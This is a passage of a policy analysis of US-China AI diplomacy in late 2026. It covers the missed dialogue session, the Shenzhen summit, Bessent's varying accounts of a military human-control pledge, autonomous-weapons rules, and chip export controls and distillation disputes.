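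American and Chinese accounts of the speech differ over whether the dialogue already existed. Newsroom America, summarising the text released by the Treasury, reports that Bessent said the United States "has begun" a dialogue at Trump's direction. Shi and Liu, writing for Xinhua, report that he said the two countries are "currently establishing" one. The September texts had differed in the same way. Shi and Liu mention the aim of guarding against shared risks, but leave out model testing and the warning about differences.

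AI was a small part of the evening. Bessent spent most of the speech on trade and investment, and Sedensky's report on the gala does not mention AI. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the guests that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation".

### Whether officials met in November

There is no public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Neither government appears to have announced a date, place, delegation, agenda or result. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month, and no later report has established whether they took place.

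A secret meeting seems unlikely, given how the two governments disclosed other meetings. The White House announced the Geneva session of 2024 the day before it took place. Bessent spoke to reporters straight after the New York talks in September, and Global Times reported the Chinese commerce ministry's confirmation of an AI session four days later. The same ministry took six days to disclose the Board of Trade's first meeting. A second AI session would have shown that both presidents had kept their word, so officials had a reason to publicise it.

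On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent discussed the trip's achievements on the American business channel CNBC, which gave him an especially good opportunity to mention any AI session. The Reuters account of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention one. It leads with his statement that the two presidents had reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

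Less formal contact is more plausible. Bessent was in Shenzhen and could have discussed AI with Chinese officials there, and technical staff may have exchanged drafts about the incident channel. Governments seldom announce such contacts. But these would count as the exchange the two governments had promised in writing only if they chose to call them that.

#### Why the leaders' meeting does not count as the session

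The two governments could also point to the presidents' own conversation on 19 November, when Trump and Xi talked about AI. On the loosest reading, this kept the September promise, because the texts required only that the two countries exchange views by, or in, November.

But the texts described a "next" exchange, and the only earlier one in 2026 was between delegations of officials in New York. Bessent also said in his speech that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, according to Reuters, which would be an odd way to describe a session of the dialogue. And the presidents had an hour, in which they also had trade, farm purchases and Iran to discuss, so they could not have compared methods of testing models.

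Neither government has explained the missing session. The simplest explanation is that the same few people handle AI and trade. Greer, He Lifeng and their staffs had to launch a Board of Trade and maintain a tariff truce, both of which had more immediate consequences than a discussion of AI risk. The American chip restrictions issued on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, may also have made Chinese officials less willing to attend, but no source reports that China postponed or cancelled a session.

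### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen alongside the APEC leaders' summit on 18–19 November. It was their third meeting of the year. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

#### Trump's speech to APEC leaders

Trump addressed the other APEC leaders before he met Xi, and he started with AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. He then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" or anything else that would "control and stifle" the technology, and that the United States would not allow it, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS, which quoted White House press pool reports.

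Anadolu's Turkish report of the speech, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has Trump opposing any form of "globalist" regulation, where the other version has "robust". The difference is important because "robust regulation" would include a strict American law, while "globalist regulation" suggests rules from an international body.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also reports his remark as being about global rules, whereas Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust", as the press pool did. "Globalist" fits better with the administration's earlier statements, since Kratsios had warned of "a globalist scheme of control" in September and Trump had rejected global controls at the UN. But Trump has also opposed strict regulation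 at home, so either word is plausible.

Trump did not announce anything to go with the speech. IANS found no mention of a new executive action, a bill or the withdrawal of a rule in the excerpts the pool circulated.

At the leaders' plenary, Trump and Xi sounded more alike than several news reports suggested when they contrasted Trump's speech with Xi's call for safety. Xi told the same audience that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries and offered $20 million to support cooperation within APEC.

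#### What each side reported from the talks

The opening remarks that Ng describes contain nothing on AI. Trump spoke about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the trade balance and American farmers. Xi spoke about managing differences and building on recent progress.

In its account of the talks that followed, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* by Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks. Xi had used the phrase about human control in Washington, and it comes from 2023 Chinese policy, so China's position had not changed noticeably since September.

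Trump's position had changed, at least in tone. In September he had written that the Justice Department was America's guardrail and that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Thorbecke reports that he later said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) also reports that he said both presidents wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

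BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and says the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", which is probably a looser version of the same remark. Its account of what they agreed needs caution, because it also says the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce beyond January, while Reuters reported after the meeting that the truce's fate was still open. It also reports Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

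The White House appears not to have published a readout, so the American account of the meeting consists of what Trump and Bessent told journalists. In September, the two governments had stated their AI commitments in matching sentences. They issued no common text after Shenzhen, and the phrases journalists quoted from the two sides differ. Trump described an agreement on guardrails, while the Chinese phrase is about what the two countries ought to do. Trump could be right that Xi agreed with him, since a call for human control is a call for guardrails of some kind. But neither side has said what the guardrails would be, so neither government can be accused of ignoring them.

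The two sides did agree at the meeting to draw up one written plan for further work, an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could cover AI, since Guo had called the AI dialogue an inherent part of that relationship.

#### How Trump could want guardrails and oppose regulation

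Trump rejected regulation and endorsed guardrails on the same day. He may not have thought about how the two statements fit together. He has used the word "guardrails" loosely all year, favouring them after the Beijing summit in May and dismissing the need for new ones in September. However, his statements can also be read as one position.

In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). A law that applies only to American companies fails that test, and rules written by an international body that China could influence might too. A guardrail that China also accepts would pass, because it slows both countries or neither. On this reading, Trump cares whether a rule would make the United States lose its lead, so the important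 feature of "joint guardrails" is that they apply to both countries.

Some joint measures, such as the incident channel or a promise to keep people involved in military decisions, also do not regulate companies. Bessent made this argument about the military understanding on CNBC, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump could support both the incident channel and the military promise without asking anything of an American developer.

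This leaves little room for anything stronger. Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed anything that would control or stifle AI. A joint rule that made developers test their models, or wait before releasing them, would control AI by any ordinary meaning of the word. If he meant it, the guardrails he has in mind must be ones that would barely affect companies.

Trump's audience probably mattered too. He had reason to refuse firmly in front of the leaders of other Asia-Pacific economies, some of which might favour international rules, and to report agreement after an hour with Xi, whom he calls a friend.

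### November's results against the September promises

| Promise in the September texts | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Establish an AI dialogue | Bessent said it had begun; Xinhua's report of the same speech said the countries were establishing it |
| Hold the next exchange "by" (US) or "in" (China) November | No announced session of officials; the presidents discussed AI on 19 November |
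| Exchange views on risks and benefits | The presidents did so briefly; neither side has published more than a few phrases |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle; neither government has announced that it is working |

In September, the White House had said that Xi accepted the name "super intelligence", but Trump left the Shenzhen meeting without a shared definition of it. Wang Yi had also said in September that both leaders would work together to prevent the misuse of AI, but no joint measure against misuse followed.

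The trade talks had also fallen behind. American officials had said before the trip that there would be no agreements to announce from the Board of Trade, although it was supposed to settle the $30 billion of tariff cuts in each direction. Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade in Shenzhen but gave no specifics. Unlike their counterparts in the AI dialogue, though, the trade officials had held their meeting, so they had a list of unfinished business and a body to work on it.

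The missed session is a worse sign than a delay of a few weeks would normally be, because holding it was the only AI commitment with a date. It was also easy to keep, since officials only had to meet, in person or by video, as they did for trade on 13 November. They did not have to agree on anything. Both presidents did speak in favour of cooperation on AI safety shortly before the deadline, and nobody on either side has said that the dialogue is in trouble. But officials also spoke well of the earlier dialogue after its Geneva session in 2024, and it never met again, so public support is not much evidence that this one will meet.

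### The Miami summit and after

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which Trump will host. Trade is the most urgent business there because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Reuters expects the two leaders to settle the truce's future and make the final decision on the tariff cuts at that meeting. Bessent told CNBC he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

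Neither government appears to have announced an AI agenda item for Miami. George Chen of The Asia Group, who was in Shenzhen for a business summit, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with an easier issue to show results and build trust. Trump also has a reason to put farmers first, since the Republicans lost ground in agricultural states in the November midterm elections. If Chen is right, the presidents may spend little time on AI in Miami and say only something brief and friendly about it.

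The summit would still be a convenient time to hold the missing AI session. The September talks in New York added AI to a trade round a few days before a presidential meeting, and Bessent and He Lifeng could do the same again. The truce's expiry makes further trade talks likely around the turn of the year, even if there is no AI session in Miami.

Neither government has announced a date for AI talks beyond that, and the action plan agreed in Shenzhen has no published deadline. Bessent pointed out in his speech that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year. Each meeting gave officials a reason to prepare something on AI. After Miami, they will need their own timetable or another summit to work towards.

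## The understanding on human control of military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The dialogue and the incident channel only require the two governments to talk, whereas this agreement would limit how their armed forces use weapons they are already buying, if both followed it. Its exact content is unclear because Bessent described it in three different ways and China has not published its own version.

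### Bessent's three versions

According to the Reuters account on AsiaOne, Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, including minor logistical ones, but requires only that a human be "involved". Its wording is also odd, because it describes the machine as making the decision. The second covers only major actions but is stricter, since the machine may not carry them out on its own. It seems to allow autonomy in minor ones. The third applies only to the launch of a major operation and does not cover what happens afterwards.

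If a general orders an attack on an island and a thousand drones then pick their own targets, the general's order satisfies the third version. The second depends on whether "major action" means the whole attack or each strike. The first would require someone to help choose each target, unless the general's order counts as involvement in all of them.

Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement but does not describe them. Bessent, a finance minister, was answering questions on television, so he may not have chosen his words with such cases in mind.

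### What China has said

China's account of the Shenzhen talks calls for human control of AI in general, which is compatible with what Bessent described but less specific. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

By early December, no Chinese official appears to have confirmed, denied or clarified the agreement, and American officials do not seem to have added to Bessent's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

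There is also no sign that defence officials negotiated a text in Shenzhen. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, was in Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, according to *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the transcript of the Ministry of National Defense's monthly press conference. His staff could have prepared a text without him, but the simplest explanation is that the presidents discussed the idea and Bessent summarised the conversation from memory. China never confirmed the agreement on the name "super intelligence" that the White House reported in September, which is a reason for some caution about an American account of what Xi accepted.

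### Comparison with the Lima statement of 2024

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi had already made a pledge about human control of weapons. It was narrower than Bessent's version and much better documented.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear weapons only | No limit stated |
| Decisions | The decision to use them | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions and operations |
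| Human role | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| Form | One sentence in each government's written readout | Spoken remarks in a television interview |
| Who announced it | Both governments | The US Treasury secretary, a day later |
| China's own version | The same words as the American one | None on the military agreement |

A nuclear attack is a major military operation by any definition, so Bessent's version would cover it too. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, so the Lima sentence offers stronger protection for nuclear weapons decisions.

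The Lima pledge required the two countries to give up very little. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said it did not come from any fear that either was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had also adopted a similar rule a month before Lima, when a Biden memorandum prohibited using AI to get around existing nuclear launch procedures, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* points out. A pledge on conventional weapons would be harder to keep, because both armed forces want drones and missiles that can work without a human operator.

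China had already avoided broader wording in 2024. Its readout left out the American sentence on military AI, which Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted. China's silence about the Shenzhen agreement may therefore reflect a habit of avoiding written commitments on conventional forces rather than disagreement with Bessent.

### What it means for a human to be involved

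Specialists describe the human role in relation to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each strike. When a human is on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When a human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

A drone whose pilot fires each missile by remote control has a human in the loop. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, can search, track and fire by itself under a sailor's supervision, because approving each burst would take too long. Chinese warships carry similar guns. The Israeli Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. A person decides when and where to launch the Harpy but does not choose the radar.

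A person is involved in all of these cases, even if only to switch the weapon on. A rule requiring human involvement therefore excludes almost nothing unless it specifies what the person must know and decide, and when.

Even when a person must approve every strike, the approval can become a formality. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender before authorising an attack. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts examined targets independently.

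Supervision has a similar weakness. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Both times, the software mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the crew nominally in charge did not stop the attack. The crews had seconds to decide and had learned to trust the system.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

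The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. After agreeing to supply the Pentagon with AI, OpenAI published contract terms in early 2026 that still cited the 2023 version.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when, how and why to use the weapon, and does not have to control it manually.

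Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons. This gap is important for the dialogue with China because fear of AI-enabled hacking helped to start the talks. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" would cover a cyberattack by the armed forces.

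Nuclear policy is stricter. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is broader than the Lima sentence because "informing" also covers the warnings and assessments a president receives before deciding.

In a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon resisted making such a principle binding. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, still said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Bessent later used much the same language. Since the Pentagon was already willing to state this principle, Bessent's wording would not necessarily require any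 change in American policy.

### China's papers to the United Nations

China has published much less than the United States about its internal rules for autonomous weapons. The best public evidence of its position is the papers it has submitted to the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

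A Chinese paper of 2022 divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it is lethal
- it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately, regardless of conditions or targets
- it can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what humans expect

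Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, since it would endanger their own troops. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would be acceptable under the Chinese definition if it complied with the laws of war. The paper says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, which includes being able to suspend them at any time.

When Chinese officials speak of human control over weapons, they may mean that someone can stop them. American officials prefer the word "judgment", and mean that someone has thought about whether to use the weapon. Neither term requires a person to approve each strike. An American commander who launched a Harpy drone after careful planning would have exercised judgment, but if nobody could call it back, it would fail China's requirement that humans can suspend a weapon at any time.

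"Involved" is weaker than either word, so both governments could accept Bessent's wording without changing their policies, which may have made it easy to agree on.

Neither country has recently been willing to sign broader commitments. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined. The US had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, while China had not.

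### Whether a pledge that nobody can check is useful

Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. The same drone can operate either way, and a software update can quickly switch it between the two. Neither government has offered inspections, and neither is likely to show a rival the code that controls its weapons.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each country would keep sealed electronic records of the human orders behind its attacks and could open them to investigators after a disputed incident. Mathematical fingerprints of the records, deposited in advance, would reveal later tampering. The records could settle an argument about a past attack, but they would not stop a country from switching to autonomous operation in a war.

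The temptation to switch would be strong. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would try to jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A drone that needs approval becomes useless when it loses its link, while one that can choose its own targets keeps fighting. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account covers this situation.

The pledge does not define "major", which makes it even harder to accuse anyone of breaking it. An invasion is clearly major, and shooting down one small drone probably is not. Sinking a coastguard ship or disabling a city's power supply could be either, and limited attacks like these might start a war between the two countries.

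The best reply to these objections is that unenforceable promises sometimes change how governments behave. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The American security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, and by late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The promise may have helped for a while, but American companies could detect break-ins and complain, whereas outsiders have no comparable way to notice that a weapon has started choosing its own targets.

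A shared rule could also influence military planning. Officers designing a new system would have to specify where a person makes the decision, and a lawyer who objected to a fully automatic attack could cite the president's agreement with Xi. But someone must first turn the agreement into orders, and neither government has announced any. Officers cannot work from the television interview, because it contains three different rules.

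If each side believes that the other keeps people in charge, it has less reason in a crisis to fear a sudden attack by machines and less reason to strike first. But it would also be more likely to assume that an attack was deliberate. If an American drone malfunctioned and hit a Chinese ship, Chinese commanders who trusted the pledge would conclude that an American had ordered the strike. The two armed forces therefore need a reliable way to explain accidents to each other.

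### The memorandum on military crisis communication

In September, the two governments promised a separate agreement that might help with this. The Chinese foreign ministry's text said the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum of understanding to strengthen crisis communication and prevention, and Xinhua reported that they would sign it "as soon as possible". The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) had reported before the summit that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. The memorandum is not part of the AI dialogue, and neither government has said it will mention AI. But it could matter more than the incident channel if an autonomous ship or aircraft caused a clash, because the armed forces would probably handle the clash themselves.

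The Chinese and US defence ministries already have some written procedures. In 2014, they signed memorandums on giving notice of major military activities and on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. A year later, they added an annex on using their direct telephone line in a crisis. Neither side has explained what the new memorandum would add.

The two armed forces' Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese armed forces' office for international cooperation. According to the U.S. Department of War's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global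 Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), stresses the need to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither account mentions AI or the signing of a memorandum.

On 15 November, the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that divisions within the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit. They do not appear to have succeeded, as neither government had announced a signing by early December.

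A signed memorandum would still depend on both sides continuing to talk. China suspended defence contacts in 2022, and when they resumed in November 2023, the Carnegie Endowment estimated that their return would remove only a small part of the risk of a clash in the western Pacific. In November 2024, days after the Lima statement, China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

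The next opportunity to sign may be a visit to China by the US defence secretary. When a reporter asked on 13 November about reports that one might happen soon, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on "dialogues at different levels".

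## Export controls and rivalry while the dialogue went on

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips abroad. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China threatened countermeasures. The two governments had also been arguing since the summer over whether Chinese developers were copying American models.

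### The November rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Those restrictions applied to the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. The New York Times found one such arrangement in Johor, Malaysia, where the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

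The new rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

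BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and sets the threshold at 12 million. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could rent roughly 750 of them from a data centre before exceeding the threshold. A company that rents a Chinese customer 400 H200s at each of two sites also exceeds it if the sites are linked to work as one.

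That still leaves Chinese developers with some computing power. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in a little under two months on 2,048 chips about as fast as the H200. With 750 chips, the same job would take about five months. But Chinese flagship models have since grown several times larger, so the threshold is low enough to be a serious obstacle.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sputnik's Chinese service reports that American officials will judge applications case by case. The rule's effect will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants.

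To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires suppliers to get licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS sees a high risk that companies in these five countries will pass chips on to China.

The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The repealed parts include a control on exporting the weights of certain AI models.

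#### The expected effect on Chinese developers

People familiar with two leading Chinese developers told Reuters, in the story The Business Times carried, that they expected delays. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, normally leaves about six months between major releases, but expects to leave a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had already fallen behind on its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

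These are forecasts from anonymous sources about a rule that had been in force for a week. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, which is more than the rule requires. Z.AI found a partial way around its shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and claimed that the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

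The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H200, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, possibly in part because of lost Chinese demand.

### The H200 and the bills before Congress

While the US government was restricting rentals, it was allowing Chinese companies to buy some of the same chips. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, and officials now review each application individually. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a supplier may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it sells for use in the United States, and the buyer must stop unauthorised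 parties from using the chips remotely.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the H200 is the best chip China can buy this way. AsiaOne reports that he said there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in doing so.

The Commerce Department had approved sales to China by Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to records that Congress released in November (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) calls the approved sales huge. This does not necessarily contradict Bessent, because a Chinese company can receive approval for an order and then not place it. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports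 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS was therefore speeding up sales to China in the months before it restricted rentals.

Many members of Congress want stricter limits. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats held a news conference on chip controls on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began. Concern grew in November after spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Federal investigators were examining whether companies had illegally rerouted chips. Nash reports that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

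Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, saw an opportunity for legislation. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), they argue that the US government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Bessent, by contrast, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

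Congress may overrule him. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to add them.

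The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Bessent says the H200 is already the limit, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop Trump from offering Xi better chips in a negotiation.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

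Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US AI models to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

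Distillation saves computing power because a developer can obtain a difficult answer once and reuse it. It cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs chips for training. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave Chinese developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

Distillation is legal, and developers in many countries use it. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a Chinese company that does this may be breaking a contract. American officials argue that some of this distillation could also amount to theft of intellectual property.

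#### The American accusations and China's answer

US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official, they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Bessent made the complaint public on 21 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), he said the government would investigate whether Chinese models were "distilled from American models" and could impose sanctions if it found that foreign developers were stealing. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese institute for trade studies, replied in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) that such threats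 could not make the United States more competitive and would only complicate cooperation on technology.

In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation on 9 September, 11 days before the New York talks. The US government does not appear to have imposed the sanctions Bessent had threatened.

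American companies have probably done more than their government to limit distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced safeguards against it, which one of Reuters' sources said had partly caused the delay to Z.AI's new model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals.

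How much this matters depends on how far Chinese progress relied on distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people who know how the Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The delay at Z.AI shows that distillation was useful to at least one company, but not that it was the main cause of China's progress. The company's other release that month suggests that its engineers can also find savings of their own.

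#### Bessent's remark about "dangerous" Chinese models

Bessent said in the CNBC interview on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. In the remarks Reuters reported, he did not name a model or an attack, or accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

Hackers anywhere can download an open-weight Chinese model, so the attacks may well have happened without any help from China. Bessent was in charge of a dialogue that could have taken up the problem directly, but his answer was for the United States to stay ahead. Ten days earlier, he had described a line on which each country would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. An attack by someone who had simply downloaded a Chinese model would be a difficult first test of that line, because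 it's possible that nobody in China would know about the attack.

### China's response

Two Chinese ministries condemned the chip rule on 17 November, the day after the announcement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also reports that he promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests.

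A commerce ministry spokesperson was more specific, saying that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", but also hoped to return to "resolving differences through consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). As of early December, China does not appear to have announced any countermeasure aimed at the rule.

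It had reasons to wait. Licences for existing data centres are not due until February, and the rule is open for public comment until 19 January. Trump and Xi also expected to meet again in December, with the trade truce due to expire on 10 January.

China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as magnets and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have let officials decide case by case whether foreign companies could buy Chinese rare earths to make advanced chips or for AI with military uses. China suspended the rules under the truce. If the truce lapses, it could reinstate them, which could hurt American AI companies more than any new measure aimed at software.

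Since 2025, Chinese officials have also made the country less dependent on American chips by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products, which may explain some of the missing H200 orders. This gives the US government less leverage, because a threat to withhold chips matters less if Chinese companies have stopped buying them. But the policy holds back Chinese developers if Bessent is right about how far behind Chinese chips are, and the demand for rented Nvidia chips abroad suggests that developers still prefer Nvidia's.

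### Whether chips or distillation are on the dialogue's agenda

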